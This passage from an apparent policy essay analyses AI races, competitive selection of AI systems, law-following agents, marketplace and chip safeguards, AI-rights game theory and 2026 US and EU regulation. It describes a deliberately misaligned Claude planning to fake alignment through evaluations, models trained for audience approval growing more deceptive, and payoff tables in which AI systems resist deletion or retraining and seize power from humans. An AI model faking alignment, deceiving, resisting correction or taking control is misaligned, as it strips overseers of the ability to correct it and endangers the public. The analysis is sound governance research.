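It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one. DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests that a small lead has little effect on who wins. That effect could become much larger if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as Cotra fears.

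Whether a wide gap is safe can depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues present another model of races between states, in which a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. But they also cite work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, presumably because a bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose.

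In the original model, only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. In practice, several AI companies release powerful systems and any of them might do serious harm, so adding rivals as a safeguard also adds possible sources of accidents. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to let the loser's precautions matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own nor their rival's capabilities choose only 55 percent of their previous safety level, provided that level was already below full safety.

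### Capability and conduct

These models vary what teams know about each other's capability. Brin mainly wants rivals to expose misconduct, which in the model means choosing a low safety level, s. Exposing misconduct has a different effect from revealing capability, because someone can penalize the misconduct.

Return to the race without luck, and suppose that a team which wins by taking less care than its rival now expects to pay a penalty, P. Overtaking is worth s − Δ − P to the laggard, so the leader can afford a safety level of

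s = (Δ + P)/e, up to 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, an expected penalty of 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.5. If the teams are level, the same penalty raises safety from 0 to 0.4. The leader also has good reason to look for evidence against the laggard, which is how Brin hopes rivals will behave.

Anyone who inspects a company's conduct usually learns about its model's capability as well. A tester who checks whether the company has examined its model for the ability to design weapons will find out roughly how capable the model is. An outside referee could publish a verdict on the precautions and keep the test scores secret, but a competitor who did the inspection would learn the scores. This is a strong reason to give the most intrusive checks to a party outside the race. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other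 enough to reach an agreement.

### What competition selects for

Even if every developer meant well, competition might still favour the wrong AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, such as their code or design, often at others' expense. They need not intend any harm. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made males spare all cubs would soon die out.

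Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA. AI systems already differ from each other, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers and companies copy the successful ones more.

His main example compares a system that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options, though it may seldom use them. When it can profit from an undetected offence, it will outperform the first, and companies will then adopt more systems like it. A developer who builds a scrupulous system can't prevent this, because other developers will build less scrupulous ones.

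Over many generations, a small advantage is enough for a rule to become dominant. Suppose 1 percent of systems have the looser rule, and each generation they are copied 10 percent more than the rest. They become the majority after 49 generations. That would take more than 1,200 years for a species with 25-year generations, but about four years for software that developers replace every month.

Brin could answer that honest systems will spread instead if being exposed by rivals sets the looser systems back by more than their 10 percent advantage. But a system can avoid exposure by behaving well or by hiding its behaviour better, so the threat of exposure favours both. Which kind of system spreads depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

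In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a related worry by training language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so the 188.6 percent increase may start from a small base, and simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones. The models also competed for approval and earned nothing for exposing each other's lies, which is what Brin proposes to reward.

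### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, where breeders can select for docility. Engineers have even more control than breeders, since they can predict some of the effects of a change, redesign a system in one large step and borrow features from a competitor's product. A fiercely competitive market can therefore produce obedient AI systems, as long as buyers want obedience.

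This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish systems. It is less reassuring about deception, because buyers can only select for honesty they can recognise. A dog's bad temper is obvious once it bites, but the owner of a sales program that misleads customers may think the program is just very good at selling.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make very capable AI systems dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds it strange that this risk gets less attention than the argument that any intelligent system will want to preserve itself to reach its goals.

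People control the supply of computing power for now, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that they will at first decide which AI systems receive it, and so which lines of descent grow. Brin's scheme would loosen that control. It would deliberately create Lewontin's conditions by rewarding AI systems with computing power and the right to split. The scheme resembles breeding if human judges hand out those rewards, but it moves closer to the feral case if AI systems decide among themselves which systems to deal with and which to deny resources.

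Researchers are beginning to study such selection directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents built on language models answer arithmetic problems in a market that rewards either accuracy or low use of tokens, the units of text the models process. The agents cannot scheme or plan against each other. This design makes it easier to see what the market itself selects for, but it leaves out the policing that Brin's argument depends on.

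### Whether "arms race" is the right name

These arguments don't depend on abnormal growth in military spending, the test behind Paul Scharre's denial that AI is an arms race in the strict sense. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state divides a fixed budget between performance and safety, so it can abandon every precaution without spending more, and the change would not show up in its total spending.

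But Scharre's caution about the term matters in practice, because what the players believe about a race affects how much care they take. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American officials feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk, because states then expect a small lead to matter more than it does. A government that calls AI an arms race without good evidence may therefore make its own developers less careful.

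### The race to the top

Competition can also reward care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to win staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a company publishes.

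In the earlier example of North and South, each developer gains 1 by hurrying. Suppose that staff and customers move to whichever developer is more careful, so that it gains b and the other loses b. If South is careful, North gets 3 by being careful and 4 − b by hurrying. If South hurries, North gets 1 + b by being careful and 2 by hurrying. Being careful is better in both cases when b is greater than 1. Once both developers are careful, neither draws staff or customers from the other, but each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if both hurried.

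This can work without a fine or a referee, but only for practices that outsiders can see. Recruits can find out whether a company publishes its safety research, but they will have more trouble learning whether it shortened a test last month. Amodei also relies on his own experience of recruiting, and he runs a company that benefits if people believe him. The mechanism is plausible, but his account doesn't establish how often rivals copy demanding practices as well as easy ones.

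Amodei himself says the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also concedes that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. He now thinks developers also need to slow down, and he wants legislation to help. The race to the top may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, since a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to care which practices they prefer.

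## The case for building rules into the systems

A race to the top works only for practices that outsiders can see, and fines work only if a referee catches enough breaches. Building a rule into a system reduces the need to catch breaches, because a system that follows the rule does not commit them.

Such a rule also works as fast as the agent does. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent wastes $1,000 a second. If a person takes ten minutes to notice and stop it, the loss is $600,000, and a court may take years to decide who pays. A spending limit in the agent's code can block the first bad purchase. The limit applies in every market and country where the owner runs the agent. It also covers private orders, which a rival AI system or an inspector may never see.

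Every copy of a system carries the same rule, so one improvement protects everybody who deals with the system. But a flaw in the rule also reaches every copy. If a system refuses illegal requests 99.9 percent of the time, a million such requests still lead to 1,000 offences.

### Training a system to obey the law

Engineers can't write the whole criminal law in code, as they can a spending limit. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that engineers don't need to, because AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when users request them. Such an agent would find the applicable laws, track changes to them and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

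They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when that helps the user. Suppose a bribe would win the user a contract worth 10, and the fine for bribery is 30. A henchman pays the bribe if it expects investigators to catch fewer than one bribe in three, while a law-following agent refuses whatever the chance of getting caught.

The difference matters most in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, so the expected penalty may be close to zero. A human official who receives an unlawful order may still refuse, out of conscience or fear of prison. Software that only carries out its user's wishes has neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think the case for a legal requirement is strongest in government, and are unsure where else it is justified. They would prioritize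 core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and might let an agent take some legal risks.

The proposal would place legal duties on the agent itself without giving it any rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. A fine can't deter an agent that owns nothing, so the duty is more useful as a standard for judging how a developer designed the agent.

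Developers already train models on their own written rules. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers against a set of principles, and training favours the answers that fit the principles better. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions so that the company's own rules override a customer's.

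A company that writes its own constitution can also rewrite it when a rival gains ground. O’Keefe and colleagues prefer law as the main constraint because legislatures make it through a democratic process and courts settle disputes about its meaning. This argument is good in a working democracy but poor where the government passes oppressive laws. Even good laws permit a lot of harmful behaviour, and the proposal allows other constraints as well.

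### Loopholes and honest mistakes

Brin argued in WIRED that clever systems would find loopholes in any code of ethics, as lawyers do. But a lawyer looks for loopholes because a client wants something the law forbids. O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to the law to be one of the agent's own basic motives, which would give it no reason to look for loopholes. Brin's objection is therefore strong when prohibitions are added to a system with other aims, but weaker when the system has truly acquired the aim of obeying.

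It is hard to tell which kind of system the training has produced. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately created a misaligned version of Claude, meaning one with goals its developers did not want. In a test, the model's reasoning included a plan to pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. The experiment shows that passing a test is weak evidence of a law-abiding motive in a system that can recognise the test. It doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the misalignment was intentional.

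A system designed to obey the law must also understand it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report rapid progress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and by spring 2025 its o3 model had earned several A+ grades. But exams may be a poor guide to legal practice. Even large law firms' briefs often contain errors, and judges often omit part of their reasoning from published opinions, so the texts models learn from are less reliable than they look.

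Competent lawyers also disagree about how to read a law. Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance needs to cross it. An agent that follows the literal text keeps the ambulance out, and one that follows the law's purpose lets it in. Different judges can try different readings, and higher courts can correct them. But if a developer trains one reading into millions of agents, that reading takes effect in all of them at once.

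Strict obedience can also change a law's effect. People accept speed limits partly because the police overlook small breaches, and some legislators may have passed strict rules without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests that agents probably shouldn't obey every law perfectly. That is sensible, but someone then has to decide how much lawbreaking to allow, and a henchman's owner will want to allow more.

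### Owners who want the rule removed

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that there may be a market for henchmen, meaning AI systems that will break the law for their owners. Such a market would create the selection pressure that Hendrycks described, and training a system well doesn't remove its owner's temptation to give in to that pressure.

An owner tempted to remove a built-in rule needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a customer uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer keeps the weights and can retrain them, but the customer can't without permission. If the developer releases the weights openly, anyone with suitable hardware can train the rule away and share the altered copy, which the developer can't recall. Built-in rules therefore restrain ordinary users and casual wrongdoers much better than they restrain determined wrongdoers.

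O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make it an offence to knowingly possess an agent that doesn't, or hold those who deploy or use such an agent liable. For high-stakes work, they would require an agent to pass a test before deployment, because courts may struggle to detect an offence or prove its cause afterwards. They warn that badly designed approval rules could restrict innovation and personal liberty. All these measures are owner rules, and a built-in rule needs one to protect it if owners dislike it.

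### Identities and records

A business that deals with an unfamiliar agent usually can't inspect its training, but it can ask who is responsible for it. The researcher Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed giving AI systems IDs that would identify a particular running copy of a model. Their later work on "agent infrastructure" describes shared systems outside the agents that would trace actions to someone, govern how agents deal with each other, and detect and repair harm.

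Suppose an AI agent is booking a hotel room. It presents an ID that a trusted issuer has signed with a secret digital key. The hotel's computer checks the signature with the matching public key, finds who is responsible for the agent and records the booking. If the payment proves fraudulent, the hotel takes its record to the issuer, who identifies the owner.

This scheme doesn't need Brin's Soul Kernel, since the agent can run on any machine. But it depends on an honest issuer and on nobody stealing the keys. An owner can also remove the ID, so the scheme protects only businesses that refuse agents without one.

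Some of the technical groundwork exists. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" that describes its provider, its skills and how to connect to it. The card helps others find the right agent, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves well. If an agent defrauds a hotel, a secure ID lets the hotel know whom to pursue, but the ID alone doesn't prevent fraud. Detailed records also reveal a lot about the people the agents act for, so someone must decide who may read the records.

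### Rules of the marketplace

A marketplace can require an ID for entry and apply its rules to every agent inside, regardless of how its owner trained it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed doing this on a large scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade, and considers how easily problems there could spread to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, with no single agent able to do everything. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the network could do. The proposed safeguards include entry conditions, reputation and circuit breakers.

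Reputation deters fraud only if a cheat has something to lose. Suppose an agent earns 2 a day in a market and could gain 50 from one fraud. The market catches half of all frauds and expels the offender. With 100 days of trading ahead, expulsion costs 200, so the average loss from fraud is 100 and the agent does better by staying honest. But if it can return the next day under a new name, expulsion costs only one day's income, and the average loss falls to 1. A deposit of 120, which the market keeps if it catches a fraud, raises the average loss to at least 60. The deposit also shuts out honest traders who can't afford it.

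A circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges would limit losses before anyone found the agent responsible. The purchasing agent that wastes $1,000 a second would lose $5,000 if the breaker stopped it after five seconds. But a breaker triggered by sudden movements will miss slow harm. For example, prices may be very stable when agents collude to keep them high.

The market's operator can weaken any of these rules, and may want to if it earns a fee on every trade. Agents can also leave for a market with easier rules, so a market's rules are strongest when it offers something agents can't easily get elsewhere, such as access to a national payment system.

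### Limits in the chips

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which are harder to copy than software. O'Keefe and colleagues mention technical mechanisms that would keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure, limiting what someone could do with an altered model. For instance, a data centre might run only models with an approved signature, or a chip could carry a licence that expires unless an authority renews it.

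Location checks are a simpler measure. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key could still answer from another machine.

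American lawmakers have taken up location checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for location verification on advanced chips subject to export controls. These checks can show that a chip has left the country where its buyer promised to keep it. They don't show what the chip is computing, so an AI system carrying out harmful orders in an approved data centre would pass. Chips already in use may lack the necessary hardware, and someone who physically holds a chip has time to tamper with it.

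### Giving AI systems something to lose

All these rules restrict AI systems or their owners. Salib and Goldstein instead propose laws that would treat AI systems as parties with their own interests. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. Either would stop the system from reaching its goals, so it has a reason to act before the owner does.

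They model this as a game with two players, humans and AI systems. For humans, an "attack" means shutting the systems down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. For AI systems, it means permanently removing humans' power to interfere. The table gives the human payoff first.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
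| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between North and South. Threatening the AI systems with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

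A legal right not to be deleted could keep AI systems from fighting humans, but only under some payoffs. Suppose humans still make AI systems work for them, but the right leaves the systems with 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500. AI systems then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. A small change in the payoffs is enough to undo this. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give up at least 1,000 to keep the systems obedient, which leaves humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. The protection also reduces what humans get, so AI systems have reason to doubt that it will last.

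Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A treaty in which each side promised not to attack the other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small trades. For example, a system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

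### Whether trade is worth more than an attack

That total counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Suppose each player values the next round at δ times the current one, where δ is slightly below 1. Trading forever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, it is worth only 3,000, and an attack is worth more. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation wins, but below this threshold no number of rounds is enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the system being replaced in each round has the same effect as a δ of 0.999. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but a system that expects to be replaced soon has much less reason to keep the peace.

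A known end date causes a similar problem. Once fewer than 1,667 rounds are left, the remaining trades are worth less than an attack, and a rival who foresees this has reason to attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace depends on trust. Each side does best by trading if the other trades and by attacking if the other attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Let V be the value of continued trade and q the chance that the other side is peaceful. Trading is worth qV, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better when

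q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Value of continued trade | Rounds needed | Confidence needed that the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 3,000 | 20% |

When trade has only just become a better option than attack, a player must be almost certain of the other's intentions before choosing to trade. Salib and Goldstein propose granting AI systems these rights before they become dangerous, partly to signal that humans mean to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That supports the general idea, but those voters weren't trading with a party that might soon no longer need them.

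Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. A far more capable AI system might still gain by hiring people, as in the example of the surgeon and her secretary. Salib and Goldstein add that this depends on which resource limits the system. If it lacks chips, it gains by paying people to do work that would otherwise use chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, it competes with people for energy and may prefer to let them "starve in the dark".

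Even if peace lasts, its terms may be poor for humans. Suppose a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept an equal division. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises to 90 percent, they expect 72 percent from fighting and humans expect 8. Both sides still gain by avoiding war, but humans might have to accept little more than 8 percent.

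### Which rights, and for which systems

The rights could also help AI systems arm themselves, since a system that can earn money can buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Property makes these duties enforceable because it gives a system something to lose. A court could fine the system for a small breach or bar it from a market for a large one.

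This proposal conflicts with Brin's plan to let well-behaved systems reproduce by splitting. Salib and Goldstein think a right to reproduce would make humans less safe, because copying software is so easy that AI systems could soon far outnumber people and coordinate against them. They also oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems, since humans and AI systems each need to know how strong the other side is.

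Their model treats all AI systems as one player, so it can't show whether rival systems would keep each other peaceful. Systems that profited from trade with people would have a reason to stop another system from attacking those people, which would support Brin's case. But they could gain more by joining the attack if the attacker offered them a share.

Contracts also require a way to tell one AI system from another. In his WIRED essay, Brin rejects three formats for AI and credits the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf with the point that AI can't become a citizen in any of them. Contracts face a similar difficulty, because a system that can copy itself freely could move its money to a copy and leave the original with nothing for a court to take.

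## The case for binding the companies that build and run AI

If an AI system can move its money to a copy of itself, a court may find nothing to take from it. The company that built the system is easier to penalize because it has bank accounts, offices and directors who want to avoid prison. It also makes the choices that safety depends on, such as how long to test a model and when to release it.

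A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If a law makes every developer spend that month, none falls behind, just as a helmet rule puts no hockey team at a disadvantage. In a related point about aviation and medicines, Amodei wrote that one company breaking the rules can endanger the public even if most companies work safely, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

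### What each instrument would change

In the example of North and South, each developer gained 1 by hurrying. A fine F stopped this only if p, the chance that the referee caught a developer hurrying, was high enough to make p × F greater than 1. Governments can change these numbers in several ways.

Disclosure rules are the lightest way to bind developers. A law can make them publish their safety plans and report accidents, so that staff, customers and journalists can hold them to those plans. It also replaces vague promises with statements a court can find false. But a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

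An audit raises p, the probability that a regulator catches haste, because an auditor who reads the test records will notice breaches that never appear in public documents. A power to block release instead takes away the gain from haste. Suppose a blocked developer earns nothing. Against a careful rival, haste is then worth 4(1 − p) and care is worth 3, so care is better once p exceeds 25 percent. Against a hasty rival that isn't caught, haste is worth 2(1 − p) and care is worth 1, so p must exceed 50 percent. Blocking release doesn't rely on a fine, so it works even if the company couldn't pay one. But a regulator who blocks a safe model by mistake deprives the developer of all its earnings from the model and the public of a useful product.

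Liability applies after the harm, when victims sue. They have a strong motive to find out what went wrong, and no official has to list every precaution in advance. Suppose haste earns a developer 1 but raises the chance of an accident that would cost victims 100 from 1 percent to 3 percent. If the developer always pays in full, haste adds 2 to its expected costs, which is more than it gains. But a company with assets of 30 can't lose more than 30, so haste adds only 0.6 to its expected costs and the company still profits from hurrying.

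Compulsory insurance can close that gap. An insurer who can tell hasty companies from careful ones will charge the hasty ones 2 more, even if their own assets are small. Developers can also insure each other through mutual insurance. Suppose five of them, each with assets of 30, agree to pay 20 each after an accident at any of the five. Haste by one company now costs each of the others 0.4 on average, so all four have a reason to inspect it, which is Brin's reciprocal accountability applied to companies. However, the hasty company's own share of the extra cost is also only 0.4, so it still gains from haste unless the other members charge it more or expel it.

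American nuclear operators have an arrangement of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and whose ratings affect premiums at the industry's mutual insurer. This precedent is encouraging, but the institute was backed by a government regulator that could close plants. Many of the operators also served separate regions, so they risked less by sharing their methods than AI companies would.

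### The law in December 2026

The laws now in place rely mostly on disclosure.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers document their models. Those with the most powerful models also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. They may not punish whistleblowers. | Since January 2026 |
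| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year. | Audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence. Developers don't have to hire one. | SB 813 from January 2027, compulsory registration from January 2029 |

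The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and stricter duties apply to such models. The duty to report incidents is especially useful because regulators can't investigate a danger they don't know about. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, the duty's value depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident".

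The maximum fines differ widely. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarises as a law on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, allows at most $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, while $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue. If breaching SB 53 is worth more than $1 million to a company, the fine can't deter it even when detection is certain, though the publicity may well matter more than the money.

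The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given developers immunity from civil claims if a private body certified their model. Under the final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This is a large improvement, because immunity would have removed the threat of a lawsuit just when a careless certificate had made an accident more likely.

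But the law also lost some of its force. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state standards commission and the instructions for the state to develop minimum compliance and advanced safety standards. The earlier text analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have let auditors judge a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final version covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that law mainly requires a company to publish a plan and follow it, an auditor can confirm that the company did so without judging whether the plan was any good.

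Newsom has already considered going beyond these limits. An executive order he signed on 18 September moved the opening of the auditor registry up to 2027. In it, he also asked officials to study a government-verified "kill switch" and the placement of auditors inside frontier companies.

### Referees that compete

SB 813 creates a class of government-approved private auditors called independent verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the model. He argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that private experts can keep pace with the technology, while a statute would fix a single test in law. The software association replied that a Californian scheme was premature because national and international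 standards were still developing, and that a separate state regime could fragment the rules, according to a statement reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark take the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators who can show that their methods achieve it. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to achieve the outcome at the lowest cost, which gives them a reason to invent better tests. They can also pay the salaries that AI experts expect. California has adopted the licensing, but it doesn't require AI companies to buy oversight, and it doesn't set the outcomes that regulators must achieve.

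Private regulators may compete for clients by being lenient. Suppose a regulator earns 10 from a client and would lose that client by failing its model. If the regulator's licence is worth 100 and it would lose the licence if caught, it gains by passing a bad model unless the government catches more than 10 percent of such cases. The government still has to be able to catch violations, although it now has to check a few regulators rather than every test at every company.

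*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence that this danger is real. It describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second measurement. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

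That result supports private auditing but counts against letting companies choose their auditors, which is how regulators compete in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A government could instead have private regulators compete for its approval, and send more clients to those whose findings a second check confirms. Checking would be harder than in Gujarat because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

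### Amodei's steps and principles

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to airliners. He argued that outside experts should test them for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. He suggested that either an agency or a regulatory market could do the testing.

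Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
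3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November he added five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could stop a release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. And regulators could halt the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

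The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

Suppose the first model takes 90 days to develop, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Without a wait, the models take 90, 45, 22.5 and about 11 days, so the fourth arrives on day 169 and the pace keeps rising. With a 60-day wait after each model, the fourth arrives on day 349, and new models always arrive at least 60 days apart, however capable they become.

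But six such turns could still fit into a year, and the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The exemption for safety research could also become a loophole, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

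### Too weak, or too kind to incumbents

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He notes that major developers already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless bad results have consequences. He thinks companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised. In the earlier example's terms, he accepts that the principles might raise p but sees no reliable F.

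His criticism is a little harsh, because two of the five principles include a power to stop a model. It is strongest where the proposal is vague, since a power to block "unsafe" models means little until someone defines "unsafe". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in a framework proposed by OpenAI. The framework set out in detail how federal law would override state law, but said far less about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

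Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval might only legitimize dangerous work, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

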